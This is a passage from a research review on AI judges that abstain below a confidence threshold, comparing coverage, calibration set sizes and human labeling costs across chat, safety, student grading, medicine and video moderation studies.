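Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched the label on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Because the filter had already removed many of the contested pairs, the gap between 60% and 77% is probably due more to the model's lack of ability than to disagreement among experts.

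Part of the problem is that on 18 of the 92 pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18. Removing the prompt improved the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. A user could make the same change at no cost, but 18 pairs are too few to show how much it would help elsewhere.

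When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). General progress in models evidently doesn't make every kind of hard item easier to judge, at least on this small benchmark.

The human labels are limited too, because researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals on their own, about six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time could change both the labels and the models' scores.

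Fable 5's accuracy of 60% does not determine how many pairs it could decide at a 10% error limit. The models give a probability for each proposal, which could serve as a confidence score. But swapping the order of the two proposals changed these probabilities by up to 25 points, so a score from a single order would probably rank verdicts poorly. The benchmark is also too small to set a reliable threshold. If half of the pairs were used for calibration, the judge would need 22 confident verdicts on those 46 pairs, with no errors, to pass the binomial test. An expert who agrees with the labels 77% of the time would be unlikely to achieve that.

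## How coverage differs between domains

With the error rate among accepted verdicts limited to 10%, AI judges have decided about 4% of verdicts on long chemistry answers, 14% to 20% of safety comparisons and up to 60% of short science answers. The judges and confidence scores also differed, so the subject explains only part of this spread. In medicine, the most relevant study counted how often AI judges abstained but set no error limit.

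### Grading student answers

Researchers split grading between a model and people before chatbots became common judges. In *Balancing Cost and Quality*, Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to score short exam answers in English and Japanese. They used a separate sample to choose a confidence threshold meant to keep error across the whole dataset within a target. Human graders scored the answers on which the model's confidence fell below that threshold.

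At the strictest target, coverage was twice as high on questions where two human graders agreed more than average as on the rest. The final error on the low-agreement questions was also below the target. Inconsistent human scores probably made the threshold stricter than necessary, as flipped calibration labels did for SCOPE.

CHiL(L)Grader, the system of Raikote and colleagues, also learns from the teacher's corrections. It works as follows:

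1. The researchers train Qwen2.5-7B on answers that people have already graded.
2. They rescale its confidence on another graded sample, so that a confidence of 0.8 means roughly 80% accuracy.
3. The model grades a new batch. Grades at or above the threshold stand, and a teacher grades the rest.
4. The model trains on the teacher's grades, mixed with similar older examples so that it doesn't forget earlier material.
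5. The researchers rescale the confidence again before the next batch.

Raikote and colleagues report that the system graded 35–65% of answers at a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80, across three datasets. Their detailed results support a narrower claim:

| Answers | Rounds of correction | Coverage | Kappa on accepted grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining course | 1 | 35.1% | 0.882 |
| Elementary science | 1 | 36.1% | 0.764 |
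| Elementary science | 2 | 43.2% | 0.410 |
| Elementary science | 3 | 47.5% | 0.715 |
| Engineering courses, threshold 0.5 | 3 | 90.3% | 0.672 |
| Engineering courses, threshold 0.8 | 3 | 44.6% | 0.840 |

Only two results reach a kappa of 0.80, at 35.1% and 44.6% coverage. Both are well below 65%, the top of the coverage range the researchers aimed for when they chose thresholds.

The data mining result is also fragile. It comes from a batch of 131 answers, of which the model graded 46. In the previous batch, the model abstained on only three answers, so it had three corrections to learn from, which is surprisingly few for a rise in kappa from 0.458 to 0.882. The corrections came from grades already in the datasets, and no teacher took part.

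A kappa of 0.80 is hard to compare with a 10% error limit because it allows many small misses. If a question is graded from 0 to 2, and both the model and the teacher use each grade equally often, the average squared difference between two randomly paired grades is 4/3. A kappa of 0.80 allows a fifth of that, about 0.27, so the model could be one point off on 27% of answers. With grades from 0 to 4, as in the elementary science set, it could be one point off on 80% of answers. Such grades may still be useful to a teacher, but the disagreement rate would be far above 10%.

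### Graders with a 10% error limit

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage at 10% error, so its results are easier to compare with SCOPE's. Seven models gave yes/no verdicts on student answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The table shows averages for three small models (4 to 20 billion parameters) and four large ones (70 to 120 billion).

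| Answers | Accuracy, large models | Coverage, small models | Coverage, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short science answers (SciEntsBank) | 78.3% | 9.4% | 31.0% |
| Short electronics answers (Beetle) | 73.5% | 3.4% | 16.6% |
| Long chemistry answers (RiceChem) | 74.2% | 0.5% | 3.8% |

The large models were about equally accurate on electronics and chemistry, but they covered over four times as much of the electronics set. Their average AUROC was also similar, at 0.635 for electronics and 0.612 for chemistry. The difference in coverage must come mostly from the most confident verdicts, which apparently included too many mistakes in chemistry to meet the reliability target.

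Stated confidence gave higher coverage than the alternatives for the large models. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used self-consistency with five samples as the score, the large models covered at most 0.4% of any set. Across all models, the five verdicts were unanimous about 90% of the time, so a threshold could hardly separate good verdicts from bad ones.

A model whose stated confidence is accurate on average can still have low coverage. GPT-OSS-120B's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than any other model's, but the model covered only about 20% of the short science answers, well below the average for large models. At a 5% limit, no model covered more than 19.5%.

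A trained score did much better on similar material. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B mark 4,562 SciEntsBank answers correct or incorrect. They then trained a classifier on human labels for a tenth of the answers. Its inputs were three measures of the model's confidence, the answer's length, and how mixed the human labels were among similar answers.

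Without abstention, the model was right on 70.4% of the remaining answers. When Cong and colleagues set aside the 40% with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%, which means 60% coverage at about 10% accepted-set error. The model belongs to the small group in the table. After subtracting the 456 labels used for training, the saving is 54% of all the labels.

These figures imply that the model graded only about 41% of the set-aside answers correctly. That is worse than guessing for a correct/incorrect verdict, so reversing the verdicts would have made them more accurate. The classifier had therefore learned to spot systematic grading mistakes, which a model's own confidence is unlikely to reveal. Neither this study nor that of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues included a statistical margin, so coverage would be somewhat lower if the reliability target had to be guaranteed.

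### Medicine and law

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) let AI judges abstain by stating it in their response instead of through a confidence threshold. They took 3,800 questions from flashcards for medical students and had five language models answer each one. Ten physicians shared the labeling, with at least two per question. Nine AI judges then marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide.

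On the 200 questions that all ten physicians labeled, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority on 87.8% of answers. A single physician agreed with the majority of the other nine on 88.3%.

The better judges almost never abstained, and the two weakest abstained most often. The table shows abstention on all questions and disagreement on the 200 shared questions.

| Judge | Abstained | Disagreed with physicians when it gave a verdict |
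|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.2% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.4% | 30.8% |

The other five judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. Physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, with a median rate of 2.7% on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Most of the judges showed little or no increase.

Philipp and colleagues did not test whether the judges abstained on answers they would have gotten wrong. The effect was small at best, since even if every one of Gemma's abstentions had prevented a mistake, its error would have fallen only from about 35% to 31%. The two best judges never abstained, so they prevented no mistakes this way.

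A numerical confidence score might do much better. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate is only about two percentage points above a 10% limit. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B had a 10.6% error rate before abstaining and still covered 98% of items. Whether Gemini could keep similar coverage on clinical answers depends on how well its confidence scores separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, which the study didn't measure.

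Some clinical mistakes may be hard to catch at any threshold. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) collected 142 model outputs from rare diagnostic cases, selecting outputs that medical experts had scored at 0.25 or lower out of 1. They gave four AI judges these outputs and the correct diagnoses, and counted any score of 0.75 or higher as a pass.

| Judge | Failed outputs that the judge passed |
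|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 100% |

The set contains only failures, so these are not overall error rates. Newer judges would probably do better. Ajmal M. and colleagues also did not measure the judges' confidence in their scores, and a judge can give a high score with low confidence. They attribute the passes to fluent, well-organized explanations that hide a wrong diagnosis. If fluency also raises a judge's confidence, a stricter threshold would keep these mistakes and remove correct verdicts on less fluent answers.

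Neither study gives a coverage figure for medicine as a whole, and such a figure might not mean much. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between AI judges and experts in many settings, but also large differences between tasks, rubrics and models.

The evidence from law is thinner. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that AI grades on a Polish qualifying exam for adjudicators differed substantially from human examiners' grades. Such a judge would need an unusually good confidence score to decide many answers at a 10% limit.

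### Safety

At a 10% error limit, SCOPE covered 13.9% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and 20.0% with Qwen2.5-14B. The same judges covered 24.6% and 50.4% of MT-Bench. Badshah and colleagues describe the contrast between safe and harmful answers as typically clear, which would suggest higher coverage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The judges were right on only about 70% of the pairs, and their confidence was a fairly poor guide to which verdicts were correct (AUROC of 0.648 and 0.689). The prompt probably explains much of this, because it didn't mention safety. The judge had to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better", and the listed factors to consider were helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.

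Suppose a user asks how to break into a car, and one answer explains how while the other refuses. The judge's prompt gives it good reason to prefer the explanation, but a harmlessness label would favor the refusal. The judge may be more confident in the verdict that counts as wrong when the two answers differ more clearly. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't remove such mistakes, so the judge has to abstain on most pairs to stay within the error limit.

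Running the judges with a safety prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation, but Badshah and colleagues did not do so. If the explanation is right, much of the low coverage comes from asking the judges the wrong question, and safety comparisons may not be especially hard to judge. *PKU-SafeRLHF* avoided this problem by training one preference model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. An AI judge could likewise give two verdicts per pair, each with its own threshold.

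### Which fields can be compared

| Field | What the judge decides | Who supplied the labels | Target | Coverage | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (MT-Bench) | Better of two answers | Expert voters | 10% accepted-set error | 25–54% | Qwen2.5 (three sizes), Llama-3.1-70B |
| Safety (*PKU-SafeRLHF*) | Better of two answers | Human labelers | 10% accepted-set error | 14–20% | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B |
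| Short science answers | Correct or incorrect | Human graders | 10% accepted-set error | 31% on average | Four large models |
| Short science answers, trained score | Correct or incorrect | Human graders | None set; about 10% error measured | 60% | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Long chemistry answers | Whether the answer meets a rubric item | Human graders | 10% accepted-set error | 4% on average | Four large models |
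| Data mining and engineering courses | Grade on a scale | Course graders | Kappa of 0.80 | 35% and 45% | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade |
| Clinical answers | Correct or incorrect | Physicians | None | 94–100% | Nine models |

The clinical judges in the last row could decide almost everything because no error limit forced them to abstain, so their high coverage doesn't show that medicine is easy to automate. The kappa results can't be compared with the others either, and Funayama and colleagues used yet another target for their scores.

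The cleanest comparison between domains is chat against safety, because the judges, method and error limit were the same. Qwen2.5-14B's coverage was 30 points lower on PKU-SafeRLHF than on MT-Bench, although the unsuitable prompt may account for much of the difference.

Coverage can vary just as much within a field. The same four large models covered eight times as much of the short science set as of the chemistry set, though both sets count as education. A user planning to grade chemistry exams would learn little from an average for education.

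### Reusing a threshold on another test set

Badshah and colleagues calibrated thresholds for 10% error on one benchmark and applied them to another. Each cell shows coverage on the new benchmark, followed by the error on accepted verdicts.

| Calibrated on → applied to | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench → MT-Bench | 59.6%, 15.7% | 87.6%, 18.3% | 98.0%, 19.3% | 91.7%, 18.9% |
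| RewardBench → Chatbot Arena | 63.1%, 14.9% | 88.4%, 18.7% | 97.7%, 20.3% | 92.5%, 17.1% |
| MT-Bench → RewardBench | 35.0%, 4.9% | 58.5%, 3.9% | 67.4%, 3.5% | 61.8%, 5.3% |
| Chatbot Arena → RewardBench | 44.2%, 6.7% | 59.8%, 4.3% | 71.3%, 3.8% | 61.8%, 5.3% |
| MT-Bench → Chatbot Arena | 29.2%, 7.9% | 44.6%, 9.1% | 50.5%, 9.0% | 58.2%, 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena → MT-Bench | 39.5%, 12.2% | 52.1%, 10.3% | 56.2%, 10.7% | 55.0%, 9.9% |

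Thresholds calibrated on RewardBench are far too lenient for the two harder benchmarks, where error rose to between 15% and 20%. With its RewardBench threshold, Qwen2.5-32B accepts 980 verdicts per 1,000 items on MT-Bench, and about 189 of them are wrong. With a threshold calibrated on MT-Bench, it accepts about 506, of which 51 are wrong.

A user could not tell from coverage that the judges had become less reliable. With the same threshold, Qwen2.5-32B covered 98.2% of RewardBench and 98.0% of MT-Bench, and the other judges' coverage also changed by less than two points. The judges were about as confident on the harder items as on the easier ones, but were wrong roughly twice as often. The user would need human labels from the new benchmark to detect the higher error rate.

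In the other direction, thresholds calibrated on MT-Bench kept the error on RewardBench well below the limit, but they required 240 to 315 more human labels per 1,000 items than thresholds calibrated on RewardBench. Requesting too many labels is safer than exceeding the error limit, but a user can't know in advance which of two item sets is harder for a given judge.

Thresholds transfer fairly well between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are similarly difficult, and Badshah and colleagues conclude that they transfer. However, three of the four judges exceeded the limit when thresholds set on Chatbot Arena were applied to MT-Bench. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it by the most, 2.2 points. A similar benchmark is a reasonable source for a provisional threshold, but the user still needs some labels on the new items to check it.

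### What to calibrate separately

An evaluation that spans several domains needs a separate threshold wherever the same confidence score could mean a different chance of error. The results above point to four such cases:

- The subject or task changes, even within one field, as from short science answers to long chemistry answers.
- The label answers a different question, such as which answer is safer instead of which is more helpful.
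- The user changes the judge, its prompt or the way it produces its confidence score.
- The judge starts grading answers from its own model or a close relative.

In the clinical study by Philipp and colleagues, four of five judges marked their own model's answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. A threshold calibrated on other models' answers could therefore be too lenient when a judge grades its own model's answers. The simplest solution is to use a judge from an unrelated family.

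Setting one threshold on a pooled sample requires fewer human labels, but the error rate in the hardest domain can then be far above the target. If separate thresholds for five domains must all hold at once with 90% confidence, δ has to drop from 0.10 to 0.02 in each domain. The same correction applies when a user compares five targets.

For general chat, the separate calibration samples can be fairly small. With 200 calibration items instead of 1,000, SCOPE's coverage fell by at most six points for any of the four judges on RewardBench, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. With 50 items, it fell by as much as 19 points. A user who wants a high-probability guarantee in each domain needs more labels.

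Domains with low coverage need the largest calibration sets. If a judge can decide only 14% of safety comparisons, a calibration set of 200 contains about 28 that it would decide. The binomial test allows no errors among 28 verdicts, but a judge with a true error rate of 9% would typically make two or three. The user would need several times as many labels to set a threshold, and people would still have to label most of the comparisons. Unless the domain is very large, it probably makes more sense to have people label all of it and use the judge elsewhere.

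## Human cost compared with labeling everything by hand

An AI judge that decides 55% of the items it sees saves about 53% of the human labels on a batch of 10,000. On a batch of 1,000, the same judge saves only 28%, because people still have to label a calibration set of the same size. If escalated items take longer than average to label, the saving in labor is even smaller.

### The cost formula

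Suppose there are N items. People label n of them for calibration, and the judge covers a share c of the rest. People then label the (1 − c)(N − n) items on which the judge abstains. If each of those costs k times as much as an average item, then

- human cost = n + k(1 − c)(N − n)

The unit is the cost of labeling one average item, so full human evaluation costs N. The share saved is

- share saved = (1 − n/N) × (1 − k(1 − c))

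When k is 1, this is coverage multiplied by the share of items outside the calibration set. The table uses 500 calibration labels and the 55.4% coverage from Chatbot Arena at an 85% agreement target.

| Items | k | Cost of calibration | Cost of escalated items | Total human cost | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 223 | 723 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 500 | 4,237 | 4,737 | 53% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 500 | 44,377 | 44,877 | 55% |
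| 10,000 | 1.5 | 500 | 6,356 | 6,856 | 31% |

The size of the calibration set hardly matters for 100,000 items. The value of k matters at every size.

Difficult items also slow people down when they label everything, so k compares the escalated items with the average over all items. If k is 1.5 in this example, the items the judge decides would have taken people about 60% as long as an average item. With the same people working at the same speed, k can't exceed 1/(1 − c), or about 2.2 here, because the items the judge decides can't take negative time to label. k can be higher if escalated items go to better-paid experts.

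### Spot checks, recalibration and extra labelers

Real projects usually need more human labels than the formula includes. The table starts from the 10,000-item example with k at 1 and makes one change at a time. Full human evaluation means one label per item.

| Change | Human cost | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,737 | 53% |
| People check 5% of the accepted verdicts | 5,000 | 50% |
| Three people label each calibration item | 5,737 | 43% |
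| People label a new calibration set for every 2,000 items | 5,845 | 42% |
| Two people label each escalated item | 8,974 | 10% |

The spot checks here require only 263 verdicts, enough to measure a 10% error rate to within about two percentage points, so a user would notice if the rate had doubled.

Recalibration is necessary when the labeling rules change, because calibration labels from before the change may no longer be right. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention that TikTok's guidelines for labeling videos that may break its rules often change every month.

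The last row often understates the saving. A user who would have paid for two labels on every item still saves 53%. But a user who would have accepted one label per item, and wants a second opinion only on the contested ones, saves very little.

With spot checks, three labels per calibration item, five rounds of calibration and k at 1.5, the human work is equivalent to about 12,700 single labels, 27% more than labeling all 10,000 items once.

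### The smallest useful calibration set

For a high-probability guarantee, the judge needs a minimum number of accepted calibration items however accurate it is. If the true error rate is r, the chance of m correct verdicts in a row is (1 − r)^m. To certify with 90% confidence that the error rate is at most r, this chance has to be 10% or less. Each error among the accepted items raises the minimum:

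| Agreement to certify | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 95% | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 | 531 |

The first column counts only accepted items, so the calibration set has to be larger. If 20% of items pass the judge's threshold, people must label about 110, 225 or 1,150 items to get that many accepted ones.

Planning for the bare minimum of 22 verdicts is unwise. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time is well within a 10% limit, but it has only a 32% chance of getting all 22 right. With 91 accepted items, the binomial test allows five errors, and the same judge passes about 70% of the time.

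A 99% target makes more sense for answers with a clear right and wrong than for preferences, on which people disagree too often.

SCOPE's condition, whose guarantee holds only on average, requires at least 10, 20 or 100 accepted items for the same three targets.

A larger calibration set usually raises coverage somewhat, but whether it saves labels overall depends on the number of items. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge covers 31% of items with 50 calibration labels, 44% with 200 and 50% with 1,000. The saving is then:

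| Items | 50 calibration labels | 200 calibration labels | 1,000 calibration labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% | 35% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 43% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 31% | 44% | 50% |

Calibrating with 1,000 labels starts to save more human labeling than calibrating with 200 at about 6,900 items. This break-even point is fairly low because the calibration labels also serve as the final labels for those items, and the judge would have escalated about half of them anyway.

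Huang and colleagues compared 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration labels for Qwen3-32B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Going from 100 to 500 made the error rate and the share of correct labels accepted vary much less between runs. Going from 500 to 1,000 added little. For a batch of several thousand items, 200 to 500 labels seems a reasonable start, provided the judge labels a good share of the items.

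### Savings counted in human labels

Candès and colleagues report the share of items that need no expert label, after subtracting those labeled for calibration. They aimed to keep error across the whole dataset at or below 5%, with 95% probability. GPT-4o labeled texts in three tasks, and an image-recognition network labeled photographs in the other two.

| Task | AI error on all items | Expert labels saved | Saving from a random choice of items |
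|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 20.2% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 23.1% |
| ImageNet v2, a newer test set | 35.3% | 39.1% | 14.2% |

The last column, which isn't from the paper, divides 5% by the AI's error rate, as in the earlier example of random confidence scores. Ranking by GPT-4o's stated confidence saved about as much labeling as random choice would have on political bias, and less on misinformation. Some of the shortfall comes from calibration and the statistical margin, which the last column leaves out, but the stated confidence evidently didn't help much. The image network's scores were far more useful.

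Better uncertainty scores increased the savings on political bias labeling. Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and to estimate how uncertain the label was. The router saved 42% of expert labels, compared with 14% for GPT-4o alone and 8% for Claude alone. Training it requires another human-labeled sample, so it is more worthwhile for large datasets. A simpler change, adjusting GPT-4o's confidence according to the article's outlet, added about three percentage points to the savings.

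A user could skip calibration and accept every label whose stated uncertainty is below 10%, but the error rate then varies by task. On political bias, this saved 18% of the human labels with 3.0% error, better than the calibrated method on both measures. On the headlines it saved 63%, but with 10.1% error, and on misinformation it saved 50% with 7.1% error. The user needs some human labels to tell which of these cases applies.

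Huang and colleagues limit the error rate among accepted labels, which is stricter. At a 10% limit, the share of labels they could accept on MedMCQA ranged from 21% with Llama-3.1-8B to 55% with Llama-3.1-70B. On MMLU, which has broader exam questions, the same two models reached 41% and 80%. The study used 1,000 calibration labels, so for 10,000 questions the formula gives savings of 19% at the lowest of these shares and 72% at the highest.

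At a 5% limit on math and coding problems, the accepted share ranged from 48% to 100%. Most models were accurate enough that they barely needed to abstain, but two models with similar overall error rates could still leave very different amounts of work for humans. On the MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking was wrong 5.2% of the time and kept 95% of its answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was wrong 6.2% of the time and kept 48%, probably because its confidence scores ranked its answers less well.

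A firmer guarantee also requires more human labels. Huang and colleagues accepted 38% of Qwen3-32B's labels on MedMCQA under their average guarantee, while Geifman and El-Yaniv's older method, which has a high-probability guarantee, accepted 16%. On 10,000 questions with 1,000 calibration labels, the older method would need about 2,000 more human labels.

### Savings counted in tokens

Zeng and colleagues report that HyPAC lowered annotation cost by 78.51% on MATH-500 with a 5% limit on whole-dataset error. They measured cost in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They counted each human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer the models were allowed to write, rather than using annotators' wages or time.

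In a separate test with commercial prices, each human label was priced at the cost of generating 32,768 tokens with the reasoning model. For one pair of models, that is about 0.2 yuan, or roughly three US cents. Hiring an expert to check a solution to a competition math problem would cost far more.

The low price per human label probably makes the saving look too small. If human labels account for only part of the remaining 21.5% of cost, people labeled at most 21.5% of the test problems. At a realistic wage, tokens would add little to the total cost, and the saving would be close to the share of problems that no person labeled.

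But calibration also needs human labels, which reduces the saving. Of the 500 problems in MATH-500, Zeng and colleagues used 300 for calibration, asked for a human label on about 90% of those, and counted savings only on the other 200. Labeling the whole set with HyPAC might require human labels for up to about 320 problems, a saving of 36%. On a much larger set of similar problems, the saving would be near 78%.

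MATH-500 was also an easy case, because the reasoning model alone was wrong on 4.0% of the problems, already under the limit. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the saving was 46%. With a weaker pair of models, which solved 13% and 35% of those puzzles, the cost was 20% higher than with human labels alone. The system uses at most one human label per puzzle, so the extra cost must come from tokens the models used before a person took over. If human labels were priced realistically, this loss would almost disappear, but there would be no reason to use the models.

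*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online furniture store Wayfair that decides whether a photograph is suitable as a product's main picture. The photograph has to meet 11 rules, such as showing no people and keeping the product as the main focus. A small neural network sends each case to a quick model, to the same model with reasoning turned on, or to a person. The main reported saving is a 66% reduction in reasoning tokens compared with using reasoning every time, and it doesn't include human labor.

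Lyu and colleagues set a budget of about 20% for human review and accepted whatever accuracy resulted. The system sent 21.7% of 1,405 test items to people, saving about 78% of the human labeling. Overall accuracy was 82.8%, counting every item sent to a person as correct. Without those items, the models were right on about 78% of the cases they decided, an error rate of about 22%. We can infer little from this result about how much labeling the system could save if that error rate were limited to 10%.

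The system also used 9,358 human labels from before the launch, including those in the test set. At 78% coverage, it would have to process about 12,000 more items to save that many labels. That is few for a catalog of Wayfair's size, and the company needed the labels to approve the launch anyway, but the initial labeling would matter more in a smaller project. A simple confidence threshold, tuned on 1,403 of the labels, sent 20.0% of items to people and reached 82.0% accuracy, which is statistically indistinguishable from the trained system's.

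### Labor and money in video moderation

Chen and colleagues come closest to reporting what a company saves. TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day, and its labeling costs tens of millions of dollars a month. The paper reports reductions in human labor of 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotional content, on the condition that overall quality is no worse than with manual labeling. That condition is a looser kind of target than a fixed error rate. For sexually suggestive content, manual labeling had an F1 score of only 0.730, where 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms.

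The main text describes these reductions as achieved after deployment, but an appendix defines them as the highest possible share of videos that the model could label while meeting the quality condition. The researchers found that share by trying many pairs of thresholds and picking the best one, with no statistical margin. The appendix also gives 38.2% as the theoretical saving for sexually suggestive content, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from 27%. All three figures are better read as estimates of what the system could save than as measured reductions in hours worked.

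The workflow also limits how much human labeling the model saves. For simple issues, one person normally labels each video. With the model, a person labels only the videos on which the model is unsure, but if that person disagrees with the model, a second person decides, so these videos can take two human labels instead of one. For subjective issues, two people normally label each video, and a third breaks ties. The model replaces one of the first two, so every video still needs at least one human label, and the saving is roughly half at best.

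The reported savings in money seem too high. If a human label costs one unit, Chen and colleagues put the cost per video at 0.068 units for their own model and 0.34 to 0.51 units for a commercial model. Their savings match a calculation that counts the model's cost only for videos it labels without human help. But the model has to examine a video before anyone knows whether to escalate it to a human, so the table adds the cost of running the model on escalated videos.

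| Issue | Human labor saved | Money saved, own model: reported | Own model: charged for every video | Money saved, commercial model: reported | Commercial model: charged for every video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually suggestive content | 27% | 25% | 20% | 13–18% | −24% to −7% |
| Clickbait | 52% | 48% | 45% | 25–34% | 1–18% |
| Promotional content | 85% | 79% | 78% | 42–56% | 34–51% |

The company still saves nearly as much as it reports when it uses its own model, but labeling sexually suggestive content with a commercial model would cost more than having people label all of it. The commercial figures were projections, since the company doesn't send users' videos to outside providers.

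Training also requires human labels. TikTok trained the first of its models on one to five million human-labeled videos per issue. Even if all 200,000 daily videos concerned a single issue, a 27% saving would take about 19 days to make up for a million labels. The company already had many such labels from years of manual work. Someone without existing labels would do better with a general model and a few hundred calibration labels.

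### Savings that people's work confirms

Most of these savings were measured on datasets that people had already labeled in full. The researchers hide the labels, let the AI decide the items it is confident about, and reveal the human label for the rest. This measures coverage well, but nobody labels the escalated items during the test, so it can't show how long that labeling takes or how good it is. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the August 2026 study of factual questions, only counts the answers its judges would flag for review.

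*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) reports reviews that people actually carried out. The task was to copy names, addresses and consulting hours from French medical directories dated 1887 to 1906. Two AI models read each page, and a person looked only at the fields where the models differed. A second pair of models and a second review repeated this process, and a final reviewer settled any remaining differences between the two results. The method uses agreement between two models instead of a confidence threshold.

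For 13,595 fields, people handled 1,601 differences in one review, 1,857 in the other and 991 at the end. The total, 4,449, is about a third of the work of checking every field once and about a sixth of the work of having two people transcribe everything independently.

These figures come from an easier part of the directories, because Yi kept only 60 of 210 columns of text, mostly those on which the models agreed well. The two pairs of models disagreed on 20% and 25% of fields in the full set, but on only 12% and 14% in the columns Yi kept. The count also leaves out the work of removing advertisements from 105 pages by hand and splitting the pages into columns.

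Yi set no reliability target, but checked one accepted field in each of the 60 columns and found no errors. By the same calculation as for the smallest calibration set, the error rate could still be as high as 3.8% at 90% confidence. In a separate test on a single page, the final text had a word error rate of 0.3%. People made 186 corrections on that page, which had 380 fields, so the saving over one careful transcription was only about half.

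| Work | Target | Reported saving | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candès and colleagues | 5% whole-dataset error | 14–60% with one model | Expert labels, calibration subtracted | Simulated with existing labels |
| Huang and colleagues | 10% accepted-set error | 21–80% on exam questions | Labels accepted, calibration not subtracted | Simulated with existing labels |
| Zeng and colleagues | 5% whole-dataset error | 78.5% on MATH-500 | Tokens, with an assumed price for people | Simulated with existing labels |
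| Lyu and colleagues | About 20% human review | 66% | Reasoning tokens, without human labor | Simulated with existing labels |
| Chen and colleagues | Quality no worse than manual | 27–85% | Share of videos without a human label | Calculated from thresholds |
| Yi | None | About 67%, from the review counts | Fields checked by people | Observed |

### Time per escalated item

None of the works in the table reports a separate time for escalated items, so none provides a value for k. Chen and colleagues come closest, reporting that a person takes 35 to 80 seconds to label a video. Yi counts fields instead of measuring time.

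k is probably above 1. At Wayfair, the cases sent to people were mostly ones that even careful reviewers could disagree about, such as whether a fireplace stands out enough from the room around it. The quick model was right on 40% of them, compared with 77% of the cases it decided alone. Pairs of chatbot answers nearly equal in quality presumably also take longer to compare.

A user can measure k with almost no extra work by recording how long people spend on each item in the calibration set, which includes items both above and below the threshold. Once the threshold is set, k is the average time on items below it divided by the average time on all items in the set. If people average 70 seconds on items below the threshold and 50 seconds overall, k is 1.4, and the saving in the 10,000-item example falls from 53% to 36%.

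Showing labelers the judge's verdict may not speed up their work on escalated items. In a 2025 study that Yi cites, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found that labelers who saw an AI label on subjective tasks felt more confident but worked no faster. They also tended to defer to the AI's suggestion.

Deference is especially harmful on escalated items, where the judge is least reliable. Suppose the judge would be wrong on 35% of them and people copy its verdict on one in five. That alone makes 7% of the escalated labels wrong, even though the user paid full price for them. Yi's reviewers saw two conflicting answers instead of one suggestion, which should weaken the effect, though Yi didn't test this. Even so, the final reviewer accepted the name "Douville" from an earlier step without noticing that the printed page had "Douvillé".

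People labeling calibration items should never see the judge's verdict. If they defer to it, the judge will seem to agree with people more often than it really does, and the threshold will be too lenient for every later item.

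## Cost and error compared with accepting every AI verdict

Accepting every verdict of an AI judge requires no human labels, so abstaining is worthwhile only if human labels on the escalated items remove enough errors. On Chatbot Arena, removing one error takes about three human labels. A user who needs only an average score, not a correct label on every item, can usually manage with a small random sample of human labels.

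### Labels per error avoided on Chatbot Arena

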